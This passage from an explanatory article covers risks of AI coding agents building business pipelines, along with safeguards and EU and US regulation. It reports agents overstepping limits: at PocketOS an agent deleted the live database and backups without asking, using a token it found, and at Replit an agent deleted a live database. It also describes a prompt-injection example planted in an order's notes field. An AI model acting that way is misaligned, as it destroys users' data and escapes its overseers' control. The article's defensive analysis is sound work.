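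Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within 72 hours he announced separate development and live databases, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was still in beta at the time and that Lemkin would receive compensation.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify a live database and reads only a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the live database take effect when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. This prevents the agent from changing a live database directly, as it did in 2025, but the user still has to understand what she is approving. For example, if the agent has renamed a column, she has to confirm the rename when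 she publishes, or Replit deletes the column's data. The shop manager might not realise that the question is about her sales history.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups on 24 April 2026. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

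The agent had been doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing. *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026), a report in the AI Incident Database, says that the agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, without asking anyone. To do this, it used a token it had come across, which worked like a password. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, PocketOS hadn't realised how much the token allowed. Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both.

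PocketOS therefore had the separation that SaaStr lacked, but it didn't help because the token worked on both sides. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane emphasized these surrounding systems more than the model's decision. That seems right. Even if the agent had behaved the same way, a narrower token would have blocked the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. A confirmation step would have been less certain to help, since an agent can often confirm its own request.

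The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's description of what happened. Both stories also rely largely on what the affected customers wrote. Two incidents can't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't.

### Permissions instead of instructions

SaaStr's eleven warnings were text for a model to read, so they could make a deletion less likely but couldn't prevent one. A permission works differently because the database enforces it. For the shops, a specialist could write:

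```sql
GRANT SELECT (order_id, store_id, sold_at, amount, is_test)
  ON orders TO revenue_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, DELETE ON daily_revenue TO revenue_agent;
```

The first command lets the agent read five columns of the orders table, but not change an order or see a customer's name. The second lets it add and remove rows in the revenue table, which it has to maintain. These limits hold only if the agent can't find a more powerful password, as one did at PocketOS, so the firm has to keep such passwords out of any files the agent can open.

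A ban on all deletions wouldn't work, because a good pipeline deletes data every night. If the shops recompute the last four days to pick up late payments, the pipeline removes and replaces 16 totals, one per shop per day. A dry run, which reports what a step would do without doing it, can check this first. If it reports 5,840 rows, or four years of totals, instead of 16, the agent probably left out the date filter. A specialist could add an automatic check that stops the job whenever the count is above 16. The manager could also review the message "this will replace 16 daily totals" without reading any code.

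Backups protect the shops if these limits fail, provided the agent has no password for them and the backups go back far enough. If a pipeline overwrites good records for 60 days before anyone notices, a firm that keeps backups for 30 days has only damaged copies. Somebody should also try restoring a backup occasionally, because a backup job can fail silently, as Wu's did.

### Personal data, packages and hidden instructions

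If the agent copies the whole orders table, including names and addresses, into a dashboard that every employee can open, the revenue figures can still be right and nothing crashes. Restricting the agent to the columns it needs would prevent this leak, but not every leak. A table of staff purchases by shop and hour contains no names, yet if one person works alone in Adelaide on Tuesday mornings, her colleagues can tell which purchases are hers. The manager is more likely to notice this than a specialist who has never seen the roster. US bank examiners have been asking whether AI tools can reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

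Agents also install packages, software that other people have written and published. SaaStr warns that they often choose packages without considering security flaws, licences or whether anyone will maintain them. A package normally runs with the same permissions as the pipeline that uses it, so a malicious one could read the shops' Square password and send it to a stranger. The usual protections are a list of approved packages with fixed versions, automatic scans for known flaws, and a container that can connect only to the services it needs. Asking the manager to approve each package by name would not make the pipeline any safer.

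Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. It can work because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and may not keep them apart. For example, a customer could use the notes field of an order to tell the agent to send the customer list to a certain address before continuing. An agent that reads the notes while looking for a bug might do it. The law firm Steptoe points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the danger is greatest when the agent has access to sensitive information or authority to make transactions.

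The safest arrangement is to keep text written by strangers away from any agent that can send data out or change it. The revenue pipeline doesn't need the notes. Once the agent has built it, the nightly job is ordinary SQL, with no language model to follow a hidden instruction. The firm loses that protection if it adds a model that writes daily commentary on the orders, or an agent that repairs failed jobs, because a model then reads new text every night.

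### A bill that grows quietly

Costs can rise without any error. Replit charges for a live database's computing time and pauses the charge after five minutes without a query. A nightly job that takes ten minutes therefore uses about 15 minutes a day. If the manager asks for fresher figures and the agent schedules a query every four minutes, the charge never pauses and the chain pays for 24 hours a day, 96 times as much.

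Unlike an alert, which helps only if somebody reads it, a spending limit stops the work automatically. The limit can also stop a job before it finishes, as it did in Jin and colleagues' tests, but a missing table is easy to notice. The manager can set the limit herself because she knows what a daily revenue figure is worth to her.

### Who has to know to ask

She is less well placed to ask for most of the other safeguards:

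| Harm | Ordinary safeguard | Who has to know to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted source data | Read-only credentials, and a separate copy for building and testing | A specialist, unless the platform does it by default |
| Overwritten results | A dry run, and backups the agent can't reach | A specialist sets them up; the manager can judge the row count |
| Exposed personal data | Access only to the necessary columns | A specialist for the permissions; the manager for who may see what |
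| Unsafe packages | An approved list and an isolated container | A specialist or the agent's vendor |
| Hidden instructions | No strangers' text for an agent that can send or change data | A specialist or the agent's vendor |
| Runaway cost | A spending limit that stops the job | The manager |
| Forgotten tools that keep running | An inventory with named owners | Whoever runs the firm |

Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, had spent over 100 hours with Replit's agent and still didn't know to ask whether the two databases were separate. It would be unrealistic to expect a shop manager to ask. Replit's later change protects its customers whether or not they know about the risk. People who want requesters to use agents directly should therefore care a great deal about vendors' default settings.

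### Tools with named owners

No vendor can decide who at the shops is responsible for the connector to the new tills. The chain needs a list for this. Throwaway scripts don't have to be on it, but anything that runs again or holds a password does. An entry could be as short as this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Tool | Connector for the fifth shop's tills, version 3 |
| Used by | Daily revenue, staff bonuses |
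| May read | Sales and refunds, without customer details |
| May change | Its own staging table |
| Spending limit | $20 a month |
| Owner of the definitions | Shop manager |
| Owner of the code | Outside consultant |
| How to stop it | Revoke the connector's password |

The entry has two owners because the manager can say whether staff bonuses should include late sales but can't repair the connector. Each owner needs to be able to switch the tool off, and if one of them leaves, somebody has to take over or retire it. Writing down what each password allows would also have given PocketOS a chance to notice that its token allowed too much.

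### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design each one so that people can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, guard against trusting it automatically, overrule it and stop it.

Article 26 applies to deployers, which VDE, a German engineering association, describes as organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

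The people who oversee an agent need competence, authority and support together. The shop manager has the authority to stop her revenue pipeline but can't judge its code, while a junior analyst might understand the code but have no authority to act. Someone with both can still lack support, like the Veterans Affairs staff who sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, warns that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

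These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The consolidated text of 27 July, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires competence, training, authority and support.

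Most internal pipelines will remain outside the high-risk class even then, because the class depends mainly on what a system is for. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Tables of revenue by shop and reports on stock or delivery times aren't on the Act's list. This holds even if an agent wrote the code or a mistake could be expensive.

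The Act's rules on employment would probably apply, though, if the chain had shops in the EU and the manager asked an AI system to score each cashier from the same sales data, then used the scores to decide on promotions. If the agent had only written a fixed query that ranked cashiers by sales, lawyers could dispute whether the query was an AI system. Article 26 also leaves a deployer's other legal obligations in place, so data-protection law still applies to a firm that exposes its customers' addresses, whatever the system's risk class under the Act.

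### How US bank guidance treats tools that users make

Banks have long had to manage the risk of relying on faulty calculations. In the US, the standard reference was SR 11-7, guidance that regulators issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new guidance classifies tools by what they do and has no separate category for those that employees make for themselves. It defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets and software that only follows fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for it.

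Suppose a bank employee asks an agent for two pipelines. One adds up loan payments by branch, and the other estimates which borrowers will default. The first is arithmetic, so it falls outside the guidance. The second contains a statistical model, which appears to be covered even though the agent that wrote it isn't. Many of the mistakes found in the ELT-Bench audit, such as joins that drop or repeat rows, could occur in the first pipeline. The guidance treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, so it would cover these mistakes only indirectly, for example if the totals became inputs to a model.

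For the models it covers, the guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get things changed. An employee who asked for a model but couldn't read its code would lack the expertise, and the agent that built it wouldn't be independent. The guidance also recommends that banks consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or assumptions, and the same concern applies to 50 pipelines that share one connector.

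The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies and the supervisor of national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

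On 4 November 2026 the OCC went further and issued a framework for its examiners that does cover agents, under the name "super intelligence". It creates no new requirements either. Its main principle is that controls should grow with the possible consequences of a failure. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, highlights the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Whether an action can be undone also matters, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). By this standard, an agent that updates the shops' revenue table needs fairly light controls, but it would need much stricter ones if it could also issue refunds.

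The framework suggests that a bank describe an agent's permitted actions in testable terms and keep an inventory that links each use to an owner and a set of permissions. Mayer Brown also notes that an action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The PocketOS agent would have failed this test even if the volume it deleted had been empty. Steptoe says examiners may ask whether the people in charge have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, which is close to what Article 26 requires. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that regulators were already asking banks how they limit agents, trace their decisions and shut them down.

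### Who pays for the damage

If an agent deletes the shops' sales history, who pays will often depend on the contract with the vendor. Mayer Brown advises banks to specify in the contract what an agent may do and when it must stop and ask a person, and to require the provider to report any action outside those limits. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a chain of four shops will probably have to accept the vendor's standard ones.

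A fair division of liability would depend on what each party could have known and controlled. The vendor chooses the default settings and knows whether a deletion can be undone, so it should answer for an agent that can reach live data by default or that wrongly tells a customer her data is gone. The firm should answer for the passwords it hands over and for leaving a tool without a competent owner. The manager can answer for what she could judge, such as the definition of revenue, the spending limit and who may see the table. If she clicked "approve" on a query she couldn't read, that is poor evidence that she accepted the risk of losing the order records it affected.
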